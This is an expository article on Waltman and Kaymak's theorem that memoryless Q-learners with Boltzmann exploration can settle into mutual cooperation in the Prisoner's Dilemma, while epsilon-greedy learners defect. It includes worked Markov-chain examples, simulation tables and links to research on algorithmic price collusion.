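# Boltzmann-Exploration Q-Learning and Collusion in the Prisoner's Dilemma: Waltman and Kaymak's Result and Its Extensions

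## The Prisoner's Dilemma, Q-learning and two ways of exploring

Q-learning is a trial-and-error algorithm in which a program keeps a running estimate of what each possible action is worth, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players in which each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. *A Theoretical Analysis of Cooperative Behavior in Multi-Agent Q-learning* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2006) proved that, under certain conditions, two Q-learners that play this game many times settle on mutual cooperation rather than the expected defection, even though neither can remember what the other has done. The outcome depends heavily on how the learners explore, that is, on how they decide when to try an action that looks worse. The learners that cooperate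 in the proof use Boltzmann exploration. Under the other common method, epsilon-greedy exploration, the same learners end in mutual defection. Economists follow this work because two firms that set prices in the same market play much the same game, and when the firms cooperate, their customers pay higher prices.

### The game

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation ran an experiment in which two of their colleagues played the game a hundred times in a row. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), the story about prisoners came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to explain the game to an audience of psychologists. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go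 to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get a token sentence. Staying silent is called cooperating, and confessing is called defecting.

Without the story, the game is a table of four payoffs. Each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, and receives:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | w (3) | u (0) |
| **Player defects** | z (5) | v (1) |

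The numbers in brackets come from the computer tournament that the political scientist Robert Axelrod organised around 1980. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) calls them the "conventional values".

The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when u < v < w < z. Defection then gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, 5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates and 1 rather than 0 if the other defects, so it *dominates* cooperation. If both players defect, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices where neither player can gain by switching alone. A player who switches alone from mutual defection loses 1. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either player can gain 2 by defecting.

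Waltman and Kaymak add a second pair of inequalities, 2v < z + u < 2w, which concern players who take turns defecting while the other cooperates, so that each earns z and u in alternate rounds. The right-hand inequality makes turn-taking worse than steady cooperation, and the left-hand one makes it better than steady defection. With the conventional numbers, the condition is 2 < 5 < 6, and turn-taking earns each player 2.5 per round on average. Writers on the repeated game often require the right-hand inequality, but definitions of the game rarely include the left-hand one.

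### Repetition, punishment and memory

In a single round nothing can rescue cooperation between players who care only about their own payoffs. Repetition changes this, because a player can make its next move depend on what the other did before. Take the strategy known as grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect for ever. Suppose that a payoff one round ahead counts for gamma (γ) times as much as a payoff now, where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1. Against a grim-trigger player, cooperating for ever is worth w/(1 − γ). Defecting brings z at once and v in every later round, worth z + γv/(1 − γ) in all. Cooperation is at least as good when

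γ ≥ (z − w)/(z − v),

which comes to 2/4, or one half, with the conventional numbers. Two grim-trigger players who are at least that patient are therefore in a Nash equilibrium in which they cooperate in every round. It is one of many. By a result that game theorists call the folk theorem, any frequency of mutual cooperation from 0 to 1 can occur in some equilibrium of the repeated game. The game does need an open end. If the players know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, hence none in the round before, and the argument runs back to the start.

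All of this depends on the threat of punishment, and players need memory to punish. A *memoryless* player cannot condition its action on earlier play, so it cannot follow a rule such as "defect if the other defected". Its opponent can therefore defect without risking retaliation, and gains 1 or 2 in each round by doing so. Waltman and Kaymak conclude that mutual defection in every round is the only equilibrium between memoryless players. They chose to study such players partly because cooperation seems hardest to achieve between them.

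A memoryless Q-learner still estimates each action's value from past payoffs and keeps those estimates. An opponent's defection can therefore change the learner's later behavior by lowering one of them. But this effect is a by-product of learning and is not part of any strategy the learner could choose.

A *memory-one* learner chooses its move based on what happened in the previous round. *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022) uses learners of this type. The two players' last moves can combine in four ways, and the learner keeps a separate pair of estimates for each, so it stores eight numbers where a memoryless learner stores two. That is enough to represent grim trigger (cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after anything else) or tit-for-tat (copy the other player's last move), which won Axelrod's tournament.

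### How a Q-learner updates its estimates

Christopher Watkins introduced Q-learning in his doctoral thesis of 1989. The algorithm is for a learner that moves through a set of situations, or *states*. In state s it takes an action a, receives a payoff r and finds itself in a new state s′. It then revises its estimate of what action a is worth in state s, the *Q-value* Q(s, a), by the rule

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ],

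where the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state. The bracket holds the latest evidence on the action's worth: the payoff just received, plus the discounted value of the best thing the learner thinks it can do next. The learning rate alpha (α), between 0 and 1, is the weight on this new evidence, and the old estimate keeps the rest. Bloembergen, Tuyls and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning*, write the rule as the old estimate plus α times the difference between the bracket and the old estimate, which is the same thing rearranged. Every other Q-value stays as it was.

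Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that a single Q-learner's estimates converge to the true values if the environment follows fixed probabilities, payoffs are bounded and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. The learning rate must also shrink over time so that the sum of the rates is infinite but the sum of their squares is finite.

A second learner breaks the first of these conditions, because each player's payoffs now depend on an opponent whose behaviour changes as it learns. Learners with a constant learning rate that never quite stop exploring need not settle into fixed behaviour. This undermines an argument, set out by Waltman and Kaymak, that two Q-learners must end in a Nash equilibrium. The argument assumes that both learners eventually stop changing. Each then faces a fixed environment, in which Q-learning finds the best reply, and two best replies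 make a Nash equilibrium. For memoryless learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma, that equilibrium is mutual defection. Sandholm and Crites found this outcome in experiments in 1996, but Waltman and Kaymak had found partial cooperation in their earlier simulations of firms choosing how much to produce.

For a memoryless learner the update becomes much simpler. There is only one state, so no action can lead to a better or worse one, and Waltman and Kaymak set γ to 0. What remains is

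Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + αr.

Three rounds with the conventional payoffs show how it works. The learner has α = 0.5 and starts with Q(cooperate) = 3 and Q(defect) = 1.

In the first round, the learner tries defecting while its partner cooperates, and gets 5. Q(defect) rises to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3, equal to Q(cooperate). In the second round, both defect and the payoff is 1, so Q(defect) falls to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2. In the third round, the learner goes back to cooperating, but its partner defects again and the learner gets 0. Q(cooperate) falls to 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0 = 1.5, so defection now has the higher Q-value.

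Other learning rates turn the same three rounds into quite different estimates:

| α | Q(defect) after round 1 | Q(defect) after round 2 | Q(cooperate) after round 3 | Higher at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.36 | 2.7 | cooperate |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | defect |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 | defect |

Waltman and Kaymak's theorems assume α = 1, which makes each Q-value the last payoff received from that action. At α = 0.1, the partner's two defections have hardly changed the learner's Q-values.

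The example also shows how an estimate can become outdated. In the second round the partner had already stopped cooperating, but Q(cooperate) stayed at 3 because the learner was defecting, and Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action taken. The estimate could reflect the partner's change only after the learner cooperated again.

### Epsilon-greedy and Boltzmann exploration

A learner that always takes the action with the highest Q-value might never correct an outdated estimate for the other action. So it has to take the action with the lower Q-value some of the time, and the two usual exploration rules differ in how they determine when it does.

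Under *epsilon-greedy* exploration, the learner takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks uniformly at random from all actions, including that one. With two actions, it therefore takes the one with the lower Q-value with probability ε/2, which is 5% at ε = 0.1.

Under *Boltzmann* exploration, also called softmax or logit, the learner chooses each action with probability

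Pr(a) = exp(Q(a)/T) / Σ exp(Q(a′)/T),

where the sum runs over all the actions and T, the *temperature*, is a positive number. At a high temperature the choice is close to a coin toss. As T approaches 0 the learner almost always takes the action with the highest Q-value. With two actions the formula gives the worse one a probability of 1/(1 + exp(d/T)), where d is the gap between the two Q-values.

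Suppose the Q-values are 3 and 1. At T = 1, the agent chooses the worse action with probability 1/(1 + e²), or about 11.9%. The table shows this probability at T = 1 and two other temperatures, first for these Q-values and then with the higher one raised from 3 to 5.

| Rule | Chance of worse action, Q-values 3 and 1 | Chance of worse action, Q-values 5 and 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann, T = 2 | 26.9% | 11.9% |
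| Boltzmann, T = 1 | 11.9% | 1.8% |
| Boltzmann, T = 0.5 | 1.8% | 0.03% |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 5% | 5% |

Widening the gap lowers every Boltzmann figure but doesn't change the epsilon-greedy figure. Epsilon-greedy exploration depends only on which Q-value is higher, while Boltzmann exploration also depends on how much higher it is. *Exploration and Exploitation*, a section of an online textbook, gives this as a practical reason to prefer softmax when there are many actions, since the learner spends fewer trials on the ones that look hopeless. The table also shows that doubling the gap has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a given temperature is hard to interpret without knowing the scale of the payoffs.

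At a temperature of T = 0.1, a Boltzmann learner takes the worse action about once in 22,000 rounds if the gap in Q-values is 1, and about once in 485 million if the gap is 2. The first mistake is therefore some 22,000 times as likely as the second, and this ratio grows without limit as T falls. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, both mistakes have probability ε/2, however small ε becomes. Both rules approach always choosing the action with the higher Q-value as T and ε go to zero, but the relative frequencies of their mistakes differ greatly, and Waltman and Kaymak's opposite results for the two rules depend on that difference.

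### Cooperation as collusion

When the players are firms, cooperating means keeping the price high and defecting means undercutting. Economists call mutual cooperation collusion because it gives the firms what a cartel would, at their customers' expense. They use the word in two senses. In the weak sense, collusion is any outcome that pays the firms more than the one-shot Nash equilibrium. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, measure it with an index that is 0 when profits are at the Nash level and 1 when they are at the monopoly level. In the strong sense, high prices count as collusion only if a scheme of reward and punishment sustains them, so that a firm refrains from undercutting because its rival would retaliate. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion*, call this genuine collusion, and they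 call collusion spurious when algorithms keep prices high merely because they have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. According to *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026), current legal theory instead requires an explicit agreement, and firms that reach the same prices without one are acting legally.

Memoryless learners can collude only in the weak sense. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) describes simulated Q-learners that drift in and out of cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and rules out retaliation as the cause because the learners have no memory of past play. Learners with memory could collude in the strong sense, but this is hard to establish. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) trained 1,024 pairs of pricing algorithms that could see the previous round's prices. When one algorithm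 undercut its rival, the rival nearly always cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. This looks like punishment, but a forced price increase set off the same reaction, and the best possible deviation from the high prices would have raised the deviating firm's profit by 17.5% on average.

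## Waltman and Kaymak's proof that Boltzmann learners can cooperate

Before Waltman and Kaymak published their proof in January 2006, experiments with Q-learners in games of this kind had given conflicting results. Sandholm and Crites in 1996 and Littman and Stone in 2001 reported that the learners ended up defecting. In 2003, Stimpson and Goodrich saw mostly defection and occasionally cooperation in a generalised version of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Only Waltman and Kaymak's own simulations of competing firms pointed clearly to cooperation.

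The common argument that Q-learners must end in a Nash equilibrium implies that those firms should not have been able to cooperate. Waltman and Kaymak trace the argument to a 2002 paper by Michael Bowling and Manuela Veloso. It goes as follows, premise by premise.

1. Suppose that the learners' behaviour converges, so that each of them eventually stops changing.
2. A learner's environment was shifting only because the other learner was still learning. Once both have stopped, each faces a fixed environment.
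3. In a fixed environment, Q-learning finds the best available behaviour.
4. If the environment is an opponent with a fixed strategy, the best available behaviour is a best reply to that strategy.
5. Two strategies that are best replies to each other form a Nash equilibrium.

Waltman and Kaymak constructed a case in which two Q-learners converge, in a reasonable sense of the word, to mutual cooperation. This contradicts the argument's conclusion that two memoryless learners either end in mutual defection, their only equilibrium, or never converge. Yet none of the argument's premises looks obviously wrong, and the third rests on a theorem about single learners.

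### Assumptions and theorem

The proof needs three assumptions. The first is that the learners are memoryless, and so use the single-state update rule.

The second is a learning rate of exactly 1, so each Q-value equals the last payoff from that action. Experimenters at the time typically used rates such as 0.2 or 0.5, but Waltman and Kaymak chose 1 because it made a theoretical analysis feasible. Dolgopolov (2024), in *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, derived a formula that relates the outcome to both the learning rate and the payoffs.

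The third assumption is that the learners almost never explore. For Boltzmann learners, this means a fixed temperature T very close to 0. Experimenters more often start with a lot of exploration and gradually reduce it. This is slightly different from fixing T near 0, but both procedures end with learners that hardly explore.

Waltman and Kaymak define a learner as converging to an action if the probability that it plays that action in round t approaches 1 as t goes to infinity. A pair of learners converges to a pair of actions if each learner converges to its action in that pair. This is close to what experimenters do when they report how learners behave late in a long run.

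A Boltzmann learner at a fixed temperature always has some chance of exploring, so the probability in the definition can't reach 1. Waltman and Kaymak therefore take two limits in order. They first fix T and work out how often each outcome occurs in the long run, and then let T go to 0. "Convergence to mutual cooperation" means that the share of rounds in which both learners cooperate gets as close to 1 as one likes if T is low enough. At any positive temperature, the learners still stop cooperating from time to time and later start again. Waltman and Kaymak warn that their results need not hold under other definitions.

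Theorem 1 then gives the outcome for two Boltzmann learners under these assumptions:

- They converge to mutual cooperation if and only if w − v > 2(v − u).
- They converge to mutual defection if and only if w − v < 2(v − u).

The left-hand side is what each learner gains when both move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation. The right-hand side is twice what a learner loses by cooperating alone when the other defects. The first inequality is equivalent to w + 2u > 3v, so when u is 0, the payoff from mutual cooperation must be more than three times the payoff from mutual defection. A second theorem shows that epsilon-greedy exploration leads to mutual defection for all payoffs.

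### Sixteen states

The proof treats the two learners together as a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the present one. A learning rate of 1 keeps the number of states small because, once a learner has tried both actions, its value for each is the last payoff it got from that action. Its value for cooperation is w if the other learner also cooperated when the learner last cooperated, and u if the other defected. Its value for defection is likewise z or v.

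The state of the pair after any round consists of the two actions just played and the four stored values. Each of these six items has two possibilities, which would make 64 combinations, but the actions just played determine two of the stored values, so only 16 states remain. For instance, if both learners have just cooperated, both must now store w for cooperation.

Each of the four combinations of actions the learners can play next moves the pair to another state or, in some cases, leaves it where it is. The learners choose independently, so the probability of each move is the product of two Boltzmann probabilities. Because every action always has a positive probability, the pair can eventually get from any state to any other. A standard result about Markov chains then implies that each state has a definite long-run share of the rounds, regardless of where the learners started.

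Now let T approach 0. The four payoffs are all different, so in every state each learner has one action with a strictly higher value, and the probability that it takes that action approaches 1. Without exploration, then, each state leads to exactly one next state. Two of the sixteen lead to themselves:

- In the *cooperative state*, both learners have just cooperated, and each stores w for cooperation and v for defection. As w is higher than v, both cooperate again.
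- In the *defecting state*, both have just defected, and each stores u for cooperation and v for defection. As v is higher than u, both defect again.

If nobody explores, the pair moves from any of the other fourteen states to the cooperative or the defecting state within four rounds. Waltman and Kaymak eliminate these fourteen states in batches. They start with seven that the pair can enter only by exploring, so the long-run shares of those seven go to 0 as T does. Next they remove the states that the pair enters only from those seven or by exploring, and they continue in this way until only the cooperative and defecting states remain, with long-run shares that sum to 1 in the limit.

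Tracing the moves by hand shows that twelve of the fourteen temporary states lead to mutual defection and two to mutual cooperation. The long-run shares of the two lasting states depend on how often exploration takes the pair out of each, which in turn depends on the payoffs. Mutual defection therefore doesn't necessarily prevail, even though more temporary states lead to it.

### What follows a single defection

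In this example, learners A and B face the payoffs u = 0, v = 1, w = 9 and z = 10. They start in the cooperative state, so each stores 9 for cooperation and 1 for defection. Then B explores and defects once. The table shows what happens next, assuming that neither learner explores again.

| Round | A plays | B plays | A's values afterwards (cooperate, defect) | B's values afterwards (cooperate, defect) |
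|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | cooperate | cooperate | 9, 1 | 9, 1 |
| 1 | cooperate | defect (exploring) | 0, 1 | 9, 10 |
| 2 | defect | defect | 0, 1 | 9, 1 |
| 3 | defect | cooperate | 0, 10 | 0, 1 |
| 4 | defect | defect | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In round 1, A cooperates against a defector and gets 0, which replaces the 9 it had stored for cooperation. B gets 10, so it now values defection above cooperation. Both therefore defect in round 2 and get 1 each. This lowers B's value for defection from 10 to 1, but its value for cooperation is still 9 because it hasn't cooperated since round 0. B therefore cooperates again in round 3. A, which now values cooperation at 0, defects again and gets 10, while B gets 0 and lowers its value for cooperation to 0. After round 4, both learners store 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, and they stay in this defecting state until exploration moves them out of it.

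A defects in round 2 only because it received a payoff of 0 when it last cooperated. It has no record of what B did, though to an observer these moves would look like a betrayal, a retaliation, and a peace offer that came too late.

A single defection is therefore enough to end cooperation, but two defections in the same round are not. If A and B both explore in round 1, each gets 1, the value it already stored for defection. Their values for cooperation don't change either, so both learners cooperate again in round 2. A learner's value for cooperation can fall from w to u only when it cooperates while the other defects.

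Further exploration could restore cooperation midway. B cooperates again in round 3, and if A explored in that round, both would get 9 and return to the cooperative state. But A would have to choose an action worth 0 over one worth 1, which becomes less likely as T falls. Much of the algebra in the proof shows that such detours contribute nothing in the limit.

### What follows a single cooperative move

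Suppose instead that the pair is in the defecting state, where each learner stores 0 for cooperation and 1 for defection, and that B explores by cooperating once. B gets 0, which is what it already stored for cooperation, so its values don't change. A gets 10 for defecting, so its value for defection rises from 1 to 10, which strengthens its preference for defecting. In the next round both defect, A's value for defection drops back to 1, and the pair is back in the defecting state.

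B could repeat this mistake for any number of rounds with the same result. As long as A defects, B gains nothing from cooperating, and A gets no evidence that cooperation could be worthwhile.

To reach the cooperative state, both learners must cooperate in the same round, and one such round is enough. Each then gets 9 and stores it as its value for cooperation, while its value for defection stays at 1, so both prefer to cooperate from the next round.

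### Comparing the two escapes

So a single mistake is enough to end cooperation, but defection ends only after two simultaneous mistakes. Defection would therefore last longer if all mistakes were equally likely, but under Boltzmann exploration their probabilities depend on the Q-values. When T is small, a learner takes the worse action with a probability of about exp(−d/T), where d is the gap between its two Q-values.

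In the cooperative state the gap is w − v, and one learner has to make the mistake, which a given learner does with probability about exp(−(w − v)/T). In the defecting state the gap is v − u, and both learners have to make the mistake in the same round. Their choices are independent, so the probabilities multiply to about exp(−2(v − u)/T). These two exponents are the two sides of the inequality in Theorem 1.

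Game theorists call such an exponent the *cost* of a transition. A high cost means that exploration rarely causes the transition. States that keep a positive long-run probability as exploration goes to zero are called stochastically stable. Transitions out of these states have high costs, while transitions into them have low costs. Waltman and Kaymak instead wrote their proof using Markov chain equations. They remarked that methods from evolutionary game theory might give a more intuitive proof, but that most of their readers were probably unfamiliar with them. Even so, Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, credit them with the first application of stochastic stability to algorithmic collusion in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Xu and Zhao also compare exploration rules by the cost of a mistake, which is always 1 under rules like epsilon-greedy but equals the gap between the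 Q-values under the Boltzmann rule. They conclude that Boltzmann exploration inherently favours collusion, because colluding learners have low Q-values for the competitive actions and so rarely try them.

A short calculation turns the costs into long-run shares. Write P(C) for the share of rounds that the pair spends in the cooperative state and P(D) for its share in the defecting state. Over a long run, the pair must enter the cooperative state as often as it leaves it. It leaves when either A or B defects alone, which gives two chances, each of about exp(−(w − v)/T). It enters, in the limit, only from the defecting state and only when both cooperate at once. Therefore

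P(C) × 2 exp(−(w − v)/T) ≈ P(D) × exp(−2(v − u)/T),

and, after rearranging,

P(C)/P(D) ≈ ½ exp( [(w − v) − 2(v − u)] / T ).

As T goes to 0, the ratio's limit depends on the sign of the square bracket. If the bracket is positive, the ratio grows without bound, and the share of time spent in the cooperative state approaches 1. If it is negative, the ratio goes to 0, and the share spent in the defecting state approaches 1.

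If the bracket is exactly zero, the exponential equals 1 and the ratio is ½. The pair then cooperates in one third of the rounds and defects in two thirds. The factor of ½ arises because cooperation can end in two ways, through either learner alone, but can be restored in only one, through a joint move. Theorem 1 omits this case because neither share approaches 1, but the one-third share appears in the proof.

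### The theorem in numbers

With payoffs of 0, 1, 9 and 10, w − v is 8 and 2(v − u) is 2, so the condition for cooperation holds easily. At T = 0.5, a learner in the cooperative state defects with probability 1/(1 + exp(8/0.5)), or about 1 in 8.9 million. Either learner can defect, so cooperation breaks down in a given round with a probability of about 1 in 4.4 million.

In the defecting state, each learner cooperates with probability 1/(1 + exp(1/0.5)), or 11.9%. Both cooperate in the same round with probability 0.119 squared, or about 1.4%. In any one round, the pair is therefore about 63,000 times as likely to escape from mutual defection as from mutual cooperation.

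These learners explore often when they are defecting. In about one round in five, exactly one of them tries cooperation and gets nothing for it. Once they cooperate, exploration nearly stops, even though the temperature is the same, because the gap between the two Q-values has grown from 1 to 8.

The temperature also determines how long the pair takes to start cooperating. At T = 0.1, with the same payoffs, learners that begin in mutual defection have only about a 1 in 485 million chance per round of both cooperating, so they would probably keep defecting for hundreds of millions of rounds. Cooperation, once reached, would last for something like 10³⁴ rounds. For payoffs that satisfy the condition, then, cooperation is the lasting outcome, but the initial defection can outlast any practical experiment. Theorem 1 describes the long run and does not bound the time the learners take to reach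 it.

The conventional payoffs of 0, 1, 3 and 5, which Axelrod used, fall exactly on the boundary between the two cases, because w − v = 3 − 1 = 2 and 2(v − u) = 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. This follows from Waltman and Kaymak's theorem, though they do not discuss this example. In the limit, two learners playing for these payoffs cooperate a third of the time, rather than converging to cooperation or defection. If w were 3.1 instead of 3, they would converge to mutual cooperation, and if v were 1.1 instead of 1, they would converge to mutual defection.

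The next table compares these two games with a third, in which the condition fails. All the probabilities are for T = 0.5.

| Payoffs u, v, w, z | w − v | 2(v − u) | Chance per round that one learner alone breaks cooperation | Chance per round that both leave defection together | Outcome as T goes to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9, 10 | 8 | 2 | 1 in 4.4 million | 1 in 70 | cooperation |
| 0, 1, 3, 5 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 28 | 1 in 70 | one third cooperation, two thirds defection |
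| 0, 3, 6, 10 | 3 | 6 | 1 in 203 | 1 in 164,000 | defection |

In the last game, the gap between a learner's two Q-values is 3 in both lasting states, so a single mistake is equally likely in each. Defection prevails because ending it takes two mistakes. With the conventional payoffs, cooperation breaks down about 2.5 times as often as it forms. The formula gives a factor of 2, but it is exact only in the low-temperature limit, and a temperature of 0.5 is not very low for payoffs this small.

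### Why the temptation to defect does not matter

The condition does not include z, the payoff a player gets by defecting against a cooperator. This is surprising, since z makes cooperation hard. Two grim-trigger players, who can punish each other, must be more patient to sustain cooperation when z is higher.

For the memoryless learners, z does not affect the result because neither learner stores it in either of the two lasting states. In both states, the stored value of defection is v, the payoff from mutual defection. A learner stores z only after defecting against a cooperator, and it then defects again because z is higher than any value it could have stored for cooperation. The other learner has also switched to defection by then, so the next payoff is v, which replaces z. A larger z would not change this, since the learner would defect in that round anyway. Before its first defection,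 the learner has not yet stored z, so a high z cannot influence its choice.

Otherwise, z could matter only in the detours through temporary states, such as when a learner that stores z explores by cooperating. These detours are always rare enough to ignore whenever u < v < w < z. With u = 0, v = 1 and w = 9, Waltman and Kaymak's definition of the game allows z to be anything between 9 and 18, and the learners converge to cooperation for every such z.

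The other three payoffs do matter, and v matters most. Raising v, the payoff for mutual defection, narrows the gap that protects cooperation and widens the one that protects defection. The condition can be written as w + 2u > 3v, so offsetting an increase of 1 in v takes an increase of 3 in w. A lower u also works against cooperation, because it makes learners who are both defecting less likely to try cooperation again. It doesn't make a learner give up sooner on cooperating with a defector, since a single payoff of u is enough for that whenever u is below v.

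### Where the Nash argument goes wrong

In the cooperative state, both learners behave in almost the same way round after round, yet neither is playing a best reply. In the worked example, each gets 9 by cooperating but could get 10 by defecting while its partner cooperates. Waltman and Kaymak conclude that Q-learners can converge to something other than a Nash equilibrium. They don't say which premise of the argument fails, but their Markov chain can be used to identify it.

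The third premise, that Q-learning finds the best behaviour once the environment stops changing, fails here. A learner in the cooperative state stores a value of 1 for defection, although defecting against its current opponent would yield 10. A single learner is guaranteed to discover such an error only if it keeps trying every action. These learners do keep trying, but at a low temperature a learner in the cooperative state defects extremely rarely, and its environment stays fixed only until it does. When it defects, it finds that defection yields 10 and defects again, but its first defection has meanwhile led the opponent to stop cooperating.

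This also explains why the error comes back. After cooperation breaks down, the pair can return to it, in the limit, only through the defecting state, where both learners store a value of 1 for defection. Every long spell of cooperation therefore starts with both learners storing this low value and ends when one of them corrects it.

The learner fails to settle on defection against another Q-learner because its partner reacts, not because its learning rate is extreme. The usual convergence guarantee requires a rate that shrinks over time, but Waltman and Kaymak point out that Q-learning with a fixed rate also converges to the right values if the environment is deterministic. Against a partner that always cooperated, a learner with a rate of 1 would store a value of 10 after its first defection and defect almost always from then on.

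A result from Xu and Zhao supports this explanation. Their learners update both actions after every round, using the payoff that the unplayed action would have earned against the opponent's actual move. This requires knowledge of the payoffs, which an ordinary Q-learner lacks. Xu and Zhao prove that, in a class of games that includes the Prisoner's Dilemma, such learners always end in the Nash equilibrium, even if they never explore. In the worked example, both learners would set the value of defection to 10 after a single round of mutual cooperation, and both would defect in the next round. Ordinary Q-learners can keep cooperating because the value they store for defection dates from the last time they tried it, when the other learner was also defecting.

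## The same learners under epsilon-greedy exploration, and the 2006 simulations

In Waltman and Kaymak's second theorem, the learners still have no memory and a learning rate of 1, but they explore by the epsilon-greedy rule, with ε fixed close to 0. They then converge to mutual defection, whatever the payoffs of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Counting mistakes

The proof reuses the sixteen states. Without exploration, the Boltzmann and epsilon-greedy rules are identical, so the same two states last, and it still takes one mistake to end cooperation and two at once to end mutual defection. The rules differ in how often these mistakes happen.

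An epsilon-greedy learner makes each mistake with probability ε/2, so both learners leave mutual defection together with probability (ε/2)², or ε²/4. In the cooperative state, a given learner defects alone with probability (ε/2)(1 − ε/2). Either learner can do so, which makes the chance of a breakdown ε − ε²/2, or roughly ε. Balancing entries into the cooperative state against exits, as in the Boltzmann case, gives

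P(C) × ε ≈ P(D) × ε²/4, and hence P(C)/P(D) ≈ ε/4.

The ratio of time spent in cooperation to time spent in mutual defection goes to zero as ε does, and the payoffs do not appear in it. At ε = 0.01, a spell of cooperation lasts about 100 rounds on average and one of mutual defection about 40,000. Reducing ε to 0.001 makes cooperation last ten times as long and mutual defection a hundred times as long.

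The next table compares the two rules for the payoffs 0, 1, 9 and 10, at a learning rate of 1.

| Rule | Chance per round that cooperation breaks down | Chance per round that both leave defection |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 400 |
| Epsilon-greedy, ε = 0.01 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 40,000 |
| Boltzmann, T = 0.5 | 1 in 4.4 million | 1 in 70 |

Under epsilon-greedy exploration, how easily the learners leave an outcome depends only on the number of mistakes required, so cooperation is easier to leave than defection because it takes one mistake rather than two. Under Boltzmann exploration, it also depends on how bad each mistake looks, and here two mistakes across a gap of 1 are far more likely than one across a gap of 8.

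Economists already knew that results of this kind depend on assumptions about mistakes. Lipman and Bergin (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, showed that rare random mistakes narrow down the long-run outcomes of an evolutionary model only if one restricts how the effect of mistakes varies between states. The restriction behind the defection result is fairly loose. Xu and Zhao's more general version allows some mistakes to be ten times as likely as others, for example, as long as all their probabilities shrink in proportion to ε. The probabilities of Boltzmann mistakes shrink at different rates, which violates this condition.

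### The simulations

Waltman and Kaymak then simulated learners that violate the assumptions about the learning rate and exploration. In each run, two memoryless learners played 500,000 rounds with a fixed learning rate of 0.05, 0.20, 0.50 or 1.00. They used four sets of payoffs and did 50 runs for each combination of payoffs, learning rate and exploration rule, for a total of 1,600.

Exploration started high and faded according to

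T = 10 · 0.999994^t and ε = 0.99999^t,

where t is the round. After 500,000 rounds, T has fallen from 10 to about 0.498 and ε from 1 to about 0.0067. The table translates these schedules into the chance of taking the worse action. The Boltzmann columns use gaps of 8 and 1 between the Q-values, as in the cooperative and defecting states of the previous example.

| Round | T | Boltzmann, gap of 8 | Boltzmann, gap of 1 | ε | Epsilon-greedy, any gap |
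|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 31% | 48% | 1 | 50% |
| 200,000 | 3.01 | 6.6% | 42% | 0.135 | 6.8% |
| 400,000 | 0.91 | 0.015% | 25% | 0.018 | 0.9% |
| 500,000 | 0.498 | 1 in 9.5 million | 12% | 0.0067 | 0.34% |

Waltman and Kaymak counted the runs in which both learners cooperated in round 500,000. In almost all the others, both defected. These are the counts for Boltzmann learners, out of 50. Each column is a set of payoffs u, v, w, z, and the first row compares w − v with 2(v − u), as in Theorem 1:

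| Learning rate | 0, 1, 9, 10 | 0, 2, 9, 10 | 0, 2, 6, 10 | 0, 3, 6, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w − v against 2(v − u) | 8 > 2 | 7 > 4 | 4 = 4 | 3 < 6 |
| 0.05 | 48 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 50 | 49 | 9 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 50 | 49 | 10 | 0 |

And these are the counts for epsilon-greedy learners:

| Learning rate | 0, 1, 9, 10 | 0, 2, 9, 10 | 0, 2, 6, 10 | 0, 3, 6, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
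| 0.05 | 48 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 30 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

### At a learning rate of 1, the theorems hold

In the bottom row of each table, no epsilon-greedy pair was cooperating at the end, which matches the theory well. By the formula above, a pair at the final ε should spend only about 0.17% of its time cooperating, so even one cooperative run among the 200 would have been mildly surprising.

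Boltzmann learners cooperated in all 50 runs with the first set of payoffs that satisfies the condition, in 49 of 50 with the second, and in none with the set that fails it. Waltman and Kaymak attribute the one run without cooperation in the second set to the finite number of rounds and the remaining exploration. That is plausible, because at the final temperature the Markov chain for those payoffs gives cooperation about 99.5% of the time.

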